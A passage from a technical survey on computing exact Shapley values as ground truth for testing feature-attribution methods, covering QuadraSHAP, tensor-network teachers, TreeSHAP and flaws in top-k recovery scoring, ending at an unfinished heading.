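Another way to find the totals eₛ is to evaluate the polynomial at n points and solve for its coefficients. Linear TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees, relies on this kind of interpolation. It works well there because the polynomial's degree is at most the depth of the tree, which is often below 15. For a product kernel, the degree is n − 1. Solving for the coefficients magnifies rounding errors in the polynomial's values, and this magnification grows rapidly with the degree.

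Mohammadi and colleagues warn that interpolation becomes unstable at around 50 features. They trained Gaussian process models with 10 to 1,000 features and checked whether the attributions added up to the correct total. The table gives the average error in that total for PKeX-Shapley and for two standard choices of interpolation points.

| Features | PKeX-Shapley | Fourier points | Chebyshev points |
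|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 25 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.23 |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²² |

A limit of fifty features is too high for the Chebyshev version, which was already useless at 25. Checking the total can prove that something has failed, but it can miss errors in individual attributions that cancel out. Comparing every PKeX-Shapley attribution with its brute-force value would catch these errors at small sizes, such as ten or fifteen features.

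Numerical instability is worse in the reference Shapley values than in the method under test, because the tester will blame the method for errors in the reference values.

### QuadraSHAP: integrating instead of interpolating

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, avoid the coefficients altogether. They use the diagonal integral from the section on polynomials, which for a single bump becomes

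φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + tuⱼ) dt, with the product over every feature j except i.

Each node in QuadraSHAP is one value of t, the probability that a feature is present. A feature's factor is uⱼ if it is present and 1 otherwise, so the average factor is 1 − t + tuⱼ. QuadraSHAP multiplies these averages at each node, then takes a weighted sum over the nodes. Gauss–Legendre quadrature makes the result exact with n/2 nodes, rounded up. Two features need only one node, at t = ½, and feature 1 of the example gets (0.5 − 1)(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = −0.45.

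The method computes the full product once per node, then divides out each feature's factor in turn. It uses logarithms because a product of thousands of factors can be too small or too large for a computer to store.

Far fewer than n/2 nodes are often enough, and the paper proves a bound that gives a sufficient number. For a single bump under neutral-factor removal, the bound depends mainly on Λ, the sum of (1 − uⱼ) over the features, which is the total distance of the factors from 1. The error shrinks at least geometrically as nodes are added. Over a wide middle range, reaching a tolerance η takes roughly ½√(Λ ln(1/η)) nodes, or about 19 when Λ = 100 and η = 10⁻⁶. The user sets a tolerance, and the method finds a sufficient number of nodes before it computes any attribution. The bound covers only numerical integration error, not rounding error or, under the interventional rule, the error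 from using a small background sample.

To test the certificate, Mohammadi and colleagues explained 100 predictions from each of four kinds of model at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 features, the median certified count ranged from 4 nodes for kernel ridge regression to 43 for the odds from a logistic regression, compared with 500 for an exact answer. No input with 1,000 features actually needed more than 14 nodes. The largest error at a certified count was 7.9 × 10⁻⁹, well below the tolerance, so the bound is conservative.

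The same authors timed QuadraSHAP against PKeX-Shapley on kernel ridge models trained on 800 examples, with a limit of 300 seconds per explanation. The times below are medians in seconds.

| Features | PKeX-Shapley, exact | QuadraSHAP, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | QuadraSHAP on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.171 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 500 | 17.5 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 79.4 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
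| 2,000 | over 300 | 0.119 | 0.036 |
| 5,000 | over 300 | 0.296 | 0.082 |

At 1,000 features, QuadraSHAP was about 1,400 times faster than PKeX-Shapley, but this overstates the gain. PKeX-Shapley took 79.4 seconds here but 2.65 seconds in its own paper, and the larger training set explains less than a factor of two of the difference. If the earlier figure is fairer, the gap is nearer 90-fold. QuadraSHAP also used only five or six nodes. An exact answer would need 500, which would take about 5 seconds if time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Most of the advantage therefore comes from accepting a tiny error, and an error of 10⁻⁶ is usually harmless in an answer key.

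At these speeds, a trained kernel model with thousands of features can serve as a teacher. Mohammadi and colleagues did this with text classifiers that had 5,000 word features, using the interventional rule with 30 background texts. They tested KernelSHAP and another sampling method, SamplingSHAP, with a budget of 1,000 samples. Depending on the dataset, the largest error on a text was typically 10 to 43 per cent of that text's largest attribution for KernelSHAP and 16 to 84 per cent for SamplingSHAP. The reference values came from QuadraSHAP at higher precision, so the comparison depends on the integral formula and its implementation being correct.

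### Gaussian processes with separate interactions

A Gaussian process defines a probability distribution over functions. The functional ANOVA (FANOVA) version writes the function as a sum of components, one for each set of features, that average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) define the value of a coalition as the sum of the components whose features all belong to it. The components are then the Möbius coefficients, and the Shapley value splits each one equally among its features.

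There are 2ⁿ components, but the model builds them from products of one-feature kernels, so recursions like those in PKeX-Shapley replace the enumeration. Because the function is uncertain, each Shapley value is too, and the algorithm computes its exact mean and variance. The quadratic running time is for one feature's value, according to the PKeX-Shapley paper, so computing all n values takes n times as long.

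If the features are independent and follow the distribution assumed in the kernel, these values equal the interventional Shapley values, because averaging over an absent feature removes exactly the components that contain it. A tester could therefore use such a model to check interventional methods without drawing background rows.

### What these teachers test

A narrow bump is a severe test of how a method handles high-order interactions. Suppose 17 features each have a factor of 0.58. The output is about 0.0001, and by symmetry each feature's neutral-factor Shapley value is just under −1/17, or −0.059. The Möbius coefficients have a large total magnitude. Those for the 6,188 groups of five features sum to −81, and the coefficients for groups of other sizes cancel almost all of it. Dropping every interaction above pairs would give an output of 17.9.

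Narrow bumps have the practical drawback of being almost zero for most inputs. For exp(−Σx²) with 17 standard normal features, half of all inputs give an output below 10⁻⁷, and only about one in a thousand gives more than 0.01. A surrogate that predicts zero everywhere would have a tiny average error but give every feature an attribution of zero.

Widening the bump as features are added fixes this but weakens the interactions. The kernel ridge models in the QuadraSHAP tests divide the squared distance by the number of features, which keeps Λ near 2 whether the model has 50 features or 5,000. The coefficients for groups of m features then add up to roughly (−2)ᵐ/m!, so groups of more than about seven contribute very little. Λ is therefore a better measure than the feature count of how much interaction a squared-exponential teacher contains.

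A simpler product game lets a tester vary the difficulty directly. In Mohammadi and colleagues' version, the value is 1 when all features are present and is divided by r for each active feature that is absent. With k active features, each has a Shapley value of (1 − r⁻ᵏ)/k and every other feature has a value of zero, so the exact values come straight from a formula. With 300 active features out of 1,000, the number of nodes needed for an error of 10⁻⁶ rose from 9 at r = 1.1 to 27 at r = 10.

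Single bumps can't reproduce some behaviours of trained models. Other features can scale a feature's effect but can't reverse it, and a bump has no jumps or thresholds. Features 1 and 2 also can't interact while features 3 and 4 act separately, because every active feature multiplies every other. Even exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²), which depends only on how close two features are, is not a product of one factor for x₁ and one for x₂. Sums of bumps are more flexible and can approximate any continuous function, but may need a very large number of centres.

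## Tree-structured tensor networks as teachers

A tensor network can often build a complicated function out of products more compactly than a sum of bumps can. It stores the 2ⁿ coefficients of a multilinear function as a set of small linked tables, and the function's exact Shapley values take little computation if the links are narrow. TN-SHAP, the method that Heidari and colleagues presented at AISTATS 2026, uses tensor networks as surrogates, and some of its tests also use them as teachers.

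### Storing a large table as small ones

A multilinear function of four features has 2⁴ = 16 coefficients, one for each subset of the features. For example, the coefficients of f = (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + 2x₄) + 3x₁x₂ fit in a table with a row for each subset of {1, 2} and a column for each subset of {3, 4}.

| | 1 | x₃ | x₄ | x₃x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
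| x₁x₂ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of the table is a multiple of (0, 1, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 0, 0), so the table has rank 2. The output therefore depends on features 1 and 2 only through two numbers, A = x₁ + x₂ and B = 3x₁x₂. Features 3 and 4 determine C = x₃ + 2x₄, D is fixed at 1, and the output is AC + BD. When every feature equals 1, the output is 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9.

A tensor tree applies the same idea repeatedly, splitting each group of features in two until every branch holds one feature. Each feature enters the function at the end of its branch as the pair (xᵢ, 1). Each joint uses its own small table to combine the lists of numbers from its two branches into a new list, and the last joint produces the output. The length of these lists is the width of the links, usually called the rank or bond dimension.

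With 50 features and links of width 16, the small tables hold about 200,000 numbers in total, compared with 10¹⁵ coefficients. A tester can create a teacher by filling the tables with random numbers.

A network with narrow links can still represent a function with many terms. For example, the fifty-factor product from the section on polynomials, (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₅₀), needs a width of only 1. A polynomial with p terms needs a width of at most p.

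The required width also depends on which features share a branch. The function (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) needs a width of 1 at the top of the tree if features 1 and 2 share a branch. If features 1 and 3 share a branch, the table of coefficients has four independent rows, so the width must be 4. Heidari and colleagues grouped the features at random in their experiments and found that this worked well, though they don't claim it is the best choice.

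Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, prove the general rule for tables of coalition values. If cutting some links separates the features into two groups, the product of those links' widths must be at least the rank of the table across the two groups. They also show that the required width depends on the network's shape. Rewriting a ring of small tables of width w as a chain, known as a tensor train, generally requires a width of about w². A surrogate can therefore match a teacher easily when both have the same shape and grouping, so a tester who wants to know how well the surrogate fits unfamiliar functions should give the two different shapes or groupings.

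### Decision trees and TreeSHAP

In a tensor tree, the features are at the ends of the branches, and every branch contributes to every output. It shares little except its shape with a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the input, follows one path and returns the number stored at the end.

Alibi's *Tree SHAP*, a guide to one software implementation, attributes TreeSHAP, the exact algorithm for decision trees, to Lundberg and colleagues. The original algorithm follows the input's branch when a split tests a present feature, but if the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way.

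Suppose a tree returns 10 if x₁ and x₂ are both positive, 4 if only x₁ is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that each split divides the training examples that reach it in half. For an input with both features positive, the coalition values are 3.5 for the empty set, 7 for feature 1, 5 for feature 2, and 10 for both. The Shapley values are 4.25 for feature 1 and 2.25 for feature 2.

The calculation is fast for large trees because each end point contributes its stored number times a product with one factor per feature on the path. In the example, the end point with value 10 contributes 10 × ½ × ½ when both features are absent, and each factor becomes 1 when its feature is present. Features off the path have no effect, so the amount of computation depends on the tree's depth, not the total number of features. Because each end point adds one product, a decision tree with L end points is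 a sum of L products, which a tensor network of width L can represent. Converting a tensor network to a decision tree is rarely practical. Even x₁x₂ has no exact decision tree if the inputs are continuous, because a tree can return only finitely many values.

### From the diagonal to Shapley values

TN-SHAP relies on the diagonal integral from the section on polynomials but reaches the answer through the coefficients of a polynomial in t. The printed instructions for feature i (Algorithm 1 in the paper's preprint) amount to four steps:

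1. Choose a value of t and replace the pair (xⱼ, 1) by (t·xⱼ, 1) for every other feature j.
2. Evaluate the network with feature i present, as (xᵢ, 1), and absent, as (0, 1), and subtract the second result from the first.
3. Repeat this for n values of t and solve for the coefficients of the polynomial that passes through the n differences.
4. Multiply the coefficient of tˢ by the usual Shapley weight for a coalition of s features, and add up the results.

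This takes 2n evaluations for one feature and 2n² for all of them. Heidari and colleagues show how to halve both counts. The network is linear in each pair, so feeding it (xᵢ, 0) gives the difference in step 2 directly. For an interaction among k features, the same method replaces 2ᵏ evaluations with one.

These steps halve feature 1's Shapley value when f = x₁ and a second feature is unused (see the section on polynomials). At x₁ = 1, the difference in step 2 is 1 for every t, so the polynomial has coefficients 1 and 0. Both Shapley weights are ½, so step 4 gives ½ instead of 1.

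Step 4 needs the sum of feature 1's marginal contributions to all coalitions of each size. Feature 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition and 1 to the coalition {2}, so these sums are 1 and 1, not 1 and 0.

The missing factor is the matrix M(t) in the paper's equation 3.4, which multiplies the constant in each of the other features' pairs by 1 + t. The pair becomes (t·xⱼ, 1 + t), which equals t times the present pair (xⱼ, 1) plus the absent pair (0, 1). Multiplying out gives one term for every coalition of the other features, with a factor of t for each member, so the coefficients of the powers of t are the required sums. For f = x₁, the difference becomes 1 + t, and the answer is ½ + ½ = 1. The pseudocode for single features, pairs of features and larger groups leaves M(t) out, as does the proof of the theorem on running time. The theorem still holds because M(t) adds almost no computation.

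Integrating over t also repairs the calculation, and Heidari and Rabusseau take this route in their later method.

If followed literally, the printed steps divide the contribution of a k-feature term by the number of ways to choose k features from n. With four features, the divisors are 4 for single features, 6 for pairs, 4 for triples and 1 for the term with all four, so the ranking of the features can change. For example, suppose f = x₁ + 2.4x₂x₃, with a fourth, unused feature. When all four features equal 1, the correct Shapley values are 1, 1.2, 1.2 and 0. The printed steps give 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which moves feature 1 from third place to first.

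The program used in the experiments probably does not have this fault. On the diabetes dataset, which has ten features, its attributions had a mean squared error of about 0.0005 against full enumeration. An error that small would be surprising if the program had divided every single-feature effect by ten.

### What "absent" means inside the network

Heidari and colleagues define coalition values as averages over the absent features, under either the observational or the interventional rule. The network uses a simpler zero baseline, replacing (xⱼ, 1) by (0, 1) for each absent feature. For a multilinear function, the zero baseline and the interventional rule agree if the inputs are independent and have mean zero, because any product containing an absent feature then averages to zero. For other data, they generally differ.

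A feature map complicates this further. To represent curved functions, TN-SHAP can replace xⱼ with a function of it, such as a list of its powers or the output of a small neural network. It then treats a feature as absent by setting the mapped value to 0, which corresponds to xⱼ = 0 only if the map sends 0 to 0.

Suppose the map is x + 1 and the teacher is f = x₁. A surrogate that computes the mapped value minus 1 reproduces the teacher perfectly. But when feature 1 is absent, the surrogate returns −1 instead of 0, so the feature's attribution is x₁ + 1 instead of x₁. A surrogate that reproduces the teacher perfectly can therefore still give wrong attributions if the two functions treat absence differently. In one of their studies, Heidari and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the map to be 0 at 0.

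### When exact values are feasible

Evaluating a tensor tree with n features and width w once takes roughly nw³ multiplications, so the diagonal method is fast for a narrow tree even with hundreds of features. But an arbitrary multilinear function may need a width of 2^(n/2), which is about 33 million for 50 features, so computing exact values this way is practical only for functions that a narrow tree can represent.

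Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove related results for the interventional rule. They assume that inputs have finitely many possible values and that both the model and the data distribution are tensor networks. Their method computes exact Shapley values for networks of any shape, but evaluating a general network can itself require a great deal of computation.

Exact Shapley values for tensor trains can provably be computed in polynomial time. With polynomially many processors, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The proof builds one network for the Shapley weights and another for the coalition values, then combines them. The weights fit in a chain of tensors because they depend only on coalition size, which can be computed by counting the present features one by one along the chain.

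The data distribution can also be a tensor train, so the absent features don't have to be independent of each other, which the shortcut for polynomials required. A tester could therefore build a teacher with correlated inputs and still obtain exact interventional values.

Marzouk and colleagues extend the result to decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks by rewriting them as tensor trains. They also study binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks takes polynomial time if their width is bounded. It remains hard if only their depth is held constant, so it may still be hard for a teacher network that is shallow but wide.

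These guarantees depend on the value function as well as the model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that some versions of the Shapley value are intractable even for tree ensembles, so TreeSHAP's speed does not extend to every definition of a missing feature.

Testers have less to rely on if they want exact interactions as well as single-feature values. *Interaction Tensor Shap* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) extends the tensor-train result to the Shapley–Taylor index, one way of giving credit to groups of features, but it assumes that the weights for this index fit in a chain whose width grows only polynomially.

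### The rank sweep

Heidari and colleagues used tensor trees as teachers to find out how wide a surrogate has to be. Each of the three teachers was a multilinear function of four inputs. Two were tensor trees, one of rank 3 and one of rank 16. The third, which they call generic, was an explicit polynomial whose terms had up to three features each, with many terms missing. The students were tensor trees of rank 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 16.

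They trained each student on 10,000 inputs drawn from independent standard normal distributions and repeated every combination with ten random seeds. They then ran TN-SHAP on both teacher and student for 128 test inputs and compared the results for single features, pairs and triples. For pairs and triples, they used the Shapley interaction index, which measures what a group adds jointly beyond what its smaller subgroups add, averaged over coalitions of the other features. Each score in the table is an R squared calculated over all the values of one order together, then averaged over the ten seeds.

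| Teacher | Student rank | Fit to outputs | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, rank 3 | 2 | 0.8068 | 0.7853 | 0.8652 | 0.8428 |
| Tree, rank 3 | 4 | 0.9970 | 0.9948 | 0.9994 | 0.9970 |
| Tree, rank 3 | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.9996 | 1.0000 | 0.9997 |
| Tree, rank 16 | 2 | 0.7863 | 0.8034 | 0.7920 | 0.8726 |
| Tree, rank 16 | 4 | 0.9978 | 0.9947 | 0.9990 | 0.9996 |
| Tree, rank 16 | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.9996 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
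| Generic | 2 | 0.8751 | −5.5812 | 0.7849 | −0.0658 |
| Generic | 4 | 0.9996 | 0.9118 | 0.9991 | 0.9821 |
| Generic | 6 | 1.0000 | 0.9410 | 1.0000 | 0.9861 |
| Generic | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.9514 | 1.0000 | 0.9854 |

The two tree teachers have almost the same results because the problem is small. Splitting four features into two pairs gives a 4 × 4 table of coefficients, whose rank cannot exceed 4. Splitting off a single feature gives a table with two rows, whose rank cannot exceed 2. A "rank 16" teacher with four inputs is therefore no harder to represent than a rank 4 one. Every student of rank 4 or more can represent any of the three teachers exactly, so the small differences among these students come from training. The only informative comparison in the sweep is between rank 2 and the higher ranks.

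The results differ in a separate table in the main text, where the fit to the outputs is 0.797 for a rank 3 student, 0.860 for rank 4, 0.978 for rank 5 and 0.991 for rank 6. The score for triples rises from 0.74 at rank 3 to 0.91 at rank 4 and 0.99 at rank 5. Heidari and colleagues describe this as a critical phase transition and conclude that a rank of 5 or 6 is enough. They give the teacher's rank as 16 in the text but 14 in the table's caption.

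If this teacher also had four inputs, the poor fit at rank 4 must be a training failure, because a rank 4 student could have matched it exactly. A tree can use rank 14 or 16 only if some link has at least four features on each side, which requires at least eight inputs. The main text doesn't give the number of inputs, and the threshold could be genuine if the teacher was larger than those in the appendix. Repeating the sweep with eight or more inputs would settle whether there is a threshold.

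### A negative R squared

The R squared for single features is −5.58, compared with a fit of 0.88. R squared is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so it is negative when the estimates are worse than always predicting the average true value. At −5.58, the typical error is about 2.6 times the typical spread of the true values. If the true values barely vary, a tiny error can produce a score this low.

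Heidari and colleagues argue that this happens because most of the generic teacher's signal is in its interactions, so its single-feature Shapley values have very little variance. The score is unstable, with a standard deviation of 9.6 across the ten seeds. When they repeated the rank 2 experiment with 30 seeds, the score averaged −0.45 with a standard deviation of 2.4, while the fit to the outputs averaged 0.96.

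But equal sharing limits how small the variance of the single-feature values can be. For independent standard normal inputs, a product of m different features with coefficient c has variance c², and different products are uncorrelated. Each of the m features receives c/m times the product, so the variances of these shares add up to c²/m, or c²/(4m) when averaged over the four features. The generic teacher has no term with more than three features, so its single-feature values have, on average, at least 1/12 of the variance of its output.

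The same calculation applies to the student's errors. An error in the coefficient of a single-feature term affects the Shapley values most, contributing a quarter of its squared size. The ratio of error to variance can therefore be at most three times as large for the Shapley values as for the outputs (¼ divided by 1/12). If the fit to the outputs is 1 − e, the single-feature score should be at least 1 − 3e.

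The reported scores fall far outside this limit. With a fit of 0.88, the rank 2 students should score at least 0.63 on average. The wider students, whose fit rounds to 1.0000, should score above 0.999, but they score about 0.94 to 0.95. The limit applies to averages over the whole input distribution, so a sample of 128 test inputs could miss it by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall at every rank from 6 to 16.

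Low variance may have worsened the mismatch, but something else must differ between the teacher's values and the student's. A feature map that isn't 0 at 0 could make them differ despite a perfect fit, but it would normally affect the pairs too, and those agree to 1.0000. A general loss of numerical precision is unlikely for the same reason. The generic teacher is the only one of the three that isn't stored as a tensor tree, so perhaps the code handles it differently.

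Reporting both R squared and the error in the output's units would help in cases like this. Readers could then tell whether a bad score came from large errors or from true values that hardly vary.

### Using one routine for both sides

The near-perfect scores for the tree teachers don't show that the TN-SHAP routine computes Shapley values, because the same routine was applied to both teacher and student. They show only whether the two functions are alike. If a student reproduces its teacher exactly, any routine that depends only on the function will return the same numbers for both, whether or not those numbers are Shapley values.

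With f = x₁ as the teacher, a perfect copy as the student, and one unused feature, the faulty pseudocode returns x₁/2 for feature 1 in both models. R squared over a set of test inputs is then exactly 1, although every nonzero value is half what it should be. A routine that swapped the features' labels would also score 1. The caption in the main text describes the reference values as exact ground truth, but the appendix describes a comparison between two sets of TN-SHAP output.

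An independent check would have needed very little computation. A function of four variables has 16 coalition values per test input, so enumerating all 128 test inputs takes 2,048 evaluations of the teacher. Even adding up the attributions would reveal the error in the pseudocode, since they would sum to ½ instead of 1. Enumerating the teacher and the student separately should also show where the generic teacher's missing 5 per cent comes from.

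A larger experiment in the paper could have provided a stronger test. Heidari and colleagues generated multilinear functions of 10 to 50 features, each a sum of a few products, and fitted rank 16 trees to them. Attribution took 3.5 milliseconds per input with 10 features and 19.7 milliseconds with 50, compared with 18.7 and 447 milliseconds for KernelSHAP-IQ. They report no accuracy for this experiment because, they argue, a successful fit makes exact recovery possible in principle. But they also say that training with 40 or 50 features needed careful initialisation, so the accuracy of the fits is worth knowing.

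Exact Shapley values were available at all of those sizes because the diagonal integral works for any sum of products. A tester can implement the integral in a few lines, sharing no code with the tensor network, and check it against enumeration at ten features before relying on it at fifty.

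## Sparse high-dimensional teachers and the scoring of top-k recovery

A teacher with four inputs is too small to test how well a method works when most features are irrelevant, so Heidari and colleagues also ran TN-SHAP on teachers with 50 and 100 features, only a tenth of them active. They counted how many of the important features it found.

### The experiment and its results

The teachers were polynomials of degree 5, polynomials of degree 10 and squared-exponential functions. The surrogate was a tensor train, fitted to 500 teacher outputs in 50 dimensions and to 1,000 in 100 dimensions. Heidari and colleagues ran each combination with 100 random seeds.

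| Teacher | Features | Top-k recovery | Features found | Surrogate fidelity (R squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-5 polynomial | 50 | 0.84 ± 0.14 | 4.2 of 5 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |
| Degree-5 polynomial | 100 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 9.0 of 10 | 0.96 ± 0.06 |
| Degree-10 polynomial | 50 | 0.64 ± 0.20 | 3.2 of 5 | 0.90 ± 0.09 |
| Degree-10 polynomial | 100 | 0.76 ± 0.15 | 7.6 of 10 | 0.94 ± 0.07 |
| Squared-exponential | 50 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 4.3 of 5 | 0.98 ± 0.00 |
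| Squared-exponential | 100 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 9.8 of 10 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Heidari and colleagues don't give the value of k. The "features found" column is based on the assumption that k equals the number of active features, which is 5 in 50 dimensions and 10 in 100 dimensions.

The squared-exponential teachers have interactions of every order, yet the surrogate fitted them best, probably because a single squared-exponential bump is a product of one-variable functions. A tensor train of width 1 can represent such a product exactly with the right feature map. The degree-10 polynomials in 50 dimensions gave the worst results. With only five active features, a term of degree 10 must include at least one feature squared or raised to a higher power, and a tensor train can't represent powers unless the feature map includes them. Heidari and colleagues don't say which map they used here.

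The experiment includes no other attribution method, so the scores don't show whether a simpler method would have done better or worse on the same teachers.

### Where the protocol comes from

Heidari and colleagues attribute the protocol to Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), *Computing Exact Shapley Values in Polynomial Time for Product-Kernel Methods*, a version of the PKeX-Shapley paper under another title. In that paper, each dataset has 1,000 examples with 50 features, and the first 17 features, the active ones, determine the target. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a support vector model on each dataset, explained its output for 100 test inputs, took the 17 features that each method ranked highest, and calculated the share that were active.

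In the later experiment, only 10 per cent of the features are active, compared with 34 per cent in the original. The numbers 500 and 1,000 appear in both papers, but in Heidari and colleagues' paper they are the total number of teacher outputs used to fit the surrogate, while in Mohammadi and colleagues' paper they are the number of coalitions the competing methods sampled for each explanation. Those methods also used 100 background rows, so one that runs the model on every row for every coalition would need 50,000 model calls for 500 coalitions.

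Neither paper's description of its experiment gives the polynomials' terms or coefficients, or the distribution of the inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues print the squared-exponential target as exp(Σx²), although a bump-shaped function needs a minus sign in the exponent. Without the minus sign, the target has an infinite mean if the inputs are standard normal, so its interventional Shapley values would not exist.

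Even with the minus sign, the input distribution matters, because a narrow bump is hard to learn when most of its outputs are close to zero. With ten active features, the median output of exp(−Σx²) is about 0.0001 for standard normal inputs but about 0.04 for inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The two papers' descriptions are not detailed enough to reproduce the teachers, but Heidari and colleagues have published their code, which may supply the missing details.

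### Overlap divided by k

Top-k recovery is the fraction of the k truly important features that the method ranks among its top k.

Precision is the share of the method's list that is correct, and recall is the share of the true list that the method found. Both divide the number of features the lists have in common by the length of the respective list, so they are equal when both lists have length k. In that case, the method's list contains one wrong feature for every true feature it misses.

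A random list of k features out of D contains any given feature with probability k/D, so guessing scores k/D on average, which is 10 per cent for all six teachers in the table. With 50 features and k = 5, about 58 per cent of random lists contain no correct feature, and about one in 200 contains three or more. An average of 3.2 out of 5 is therefore far better than guessing.

In the original protocol, 34 per cent of features are active, so guessing scores 0.34. A recovery of 0.64 is then 45 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 60 per cent of the way when 10 per cent of features are active.

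### Why 100 features look easier than 50

TN-SHAP did better in 100 dimensions than in 50 on all three kinds of teacher. But k and the number of teacher calls also doubled, so the surrogate had 10 calls per feature and 100 per active feature at both sizes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that TN-SHAP works better with more features.

The larger teacher may also contain different kinds of terms. With ten active features, a degree-10 term can be a product of ten different features, with none raised to a higher power. If powers made the smaller teacher difficult to fit, the larger one could be easier. Adding inactive features to the same five-feature polynomial, with the number of calls fixed, would isolate the effect of dimension. A second experiment could then vary the number of active features.

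### A good fit can miss weak features

The surrogates for the degree-10 polynomials in 50 dimensions had an average R squared of 0.90 but missed more than a third of the features. A linear teacher shows how this can happen. Suppose

f = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 2x₄ + 2x₅,

where the inputs are independent with variance 1, and another 45 features are inactive. The output's variance is 25 + 25 + 25 + 4 + 4 = 83. A surrogate that learns the first three terms and ignores the other two explains 75 of the 83, so its R squared is 0.90. It gives features 4 and 5 zero attribution, so it recovers only three of the five active features unless it picks one of them by luck.

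Top-k recovery counts every active feature equally, whereas R squared weights each feature by its share of the variance, which is less than 5 per cent for each weak feature here. Conversely, a surrogate that returned exactly half of this teacher's output would rank every feature correctly but have an R squared of only 0.75.

Heidari and colleagues don't say whether they held back any inputs from training to compute the R squared. A tensor train of width 4 for 50 features has about 1,550 adjustable parameters, roughly three for every teacher output in the 50-dimensional experiments, so the surrogate could fit its training data closely and still be wrong elsewhere.

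### Active features or large Shapley values

The "truly important" features can mean either the active features, which are the same for every input, or the k features with the largest absolute Shapley values at one particular input. Mohammadi and colleagues use the active features. Heidari and colleagues refer to "significant-feature recovery" without defining it, but they probably also mean the active features.

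The two answer keys can disagree when an active feature has a value near zero. Let f = x₁ + x₂, with an unused third feature. All three features are standard normal, x₃ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, and x₂ is independent of both. At the input (1, 0.1, 1), the Shapley values are:

| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
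| Observational | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 and 3 |

Under the observational rule, knowing x₃ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.8. Feature 3 therefore contributes 0.8 if it is added before feature 1 and nothing if it is added afterwards, so its Shapley value is 0.4. This is higher than feature 2's value, although the teacher does not use feature 3. A method that computed the observational values perfectly would score 1 against the Shapley list and 0.5 against the active features.

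Under the zero baseline or the interventional rule, an inactive feature's Shapley value is exactly zero, so an active feature with a value of 0.001 ranks above it, but a small estimation error can reverse that order. Near-zero values are common for a squared-exponential teacher centred at zero. With standard normal inputs, the chance that at least one active feature lies within 0.1 of zero is 34 per cent for five active features and 56 per cent for ten. For the bump exp(−Σx²), neutral-factor removal gives such a feature an attribution of at most 0.01 in absolute value. A method that ranks an inactive feature above it can lose a fifth of the available score with five active features, or a tenth with ten, even though the estimation error is small.

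Active features are harder to use as the answer key when the attributions explain a trained model. The support vector models in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment use a squared-exponential kernel, which computes the distance to each training example from all 50 features. The 33 irrelevant features can therefore affect the model's output even though they were not used to generate the target. PKeX-Shapley computes exact values, so any features it misses are due to the model or the removal rule, not sampling error.

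### An easier way to find active features

If the teacher is a formula without noise, finding its active features doesn't require Shapley values. A tester can evaluate the teacher at a random input, then change one feature at a time. The output almost always changes when the feature is active and never changes when it is inactive. This takes 51 evaluations for 50 features and 101 for 100, about a tenth of the budget in Heidari and colleagues' experiment. It should score close to 1 on all six teachers.

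That method wouldn't give the Shapley values, but a score based on active features doesn't check them. In the four-feature example from the section on tensor networks, the TN-SHAP steps as printed get every nonzero value wrong and change the order of the features. Top-k recovery with k = 3 is still perfect, because features 1, 2 and 3 are the top three by both the exact and the computed values.

Comparing the attributions with exact Shapley values would be a stricter test. The shortcuts in earlier sections make those values computable in 100 dimensions for polynomials with terms of moderate size and for squared-exponential functions.

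### Ties and signs

When most features are inactive, many attributions can tie at zero, and which of them enter the top k then depends on the sorting code. In Mohammadi and colleagues' datasets, the active features are the first 17. If a faulty method gives every feature zero and the sort keeps tied features in their original order, the top 17 are exactly the active features and the method scores 100 per cent. Shuffling the columns before the test prevents this, as does giving tied features their expected score under random ordering. In the linear example above, features 4 and 5 are among 47 features tied for two places, so the expected recovery is 0.617, slightly above 0.6.

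How negative values are ranked can change the score even more. Under neutral-factor removal, a positive bump gives its active features negative attributions and its inactive features zero. Ranking from the largest signed value would put all the inactive features first, so a perfect method would score 0. Ranking by absolute value avoids this, but it would give a full score to a method that reversed every sign.

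Sometimes the sign of a Shapley value identifies the important features. Mohammadi and colleagues applied their algorithm to a measure of the difference between two samples with 20 variables. The Shapley values were consistently negative for variables 1 to 10, which had the same distribution in both samples, and positive for variables 11 to 20, whose distributions differed. Ranking the variables by absolute value could mix the two groups.

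### Choosing k

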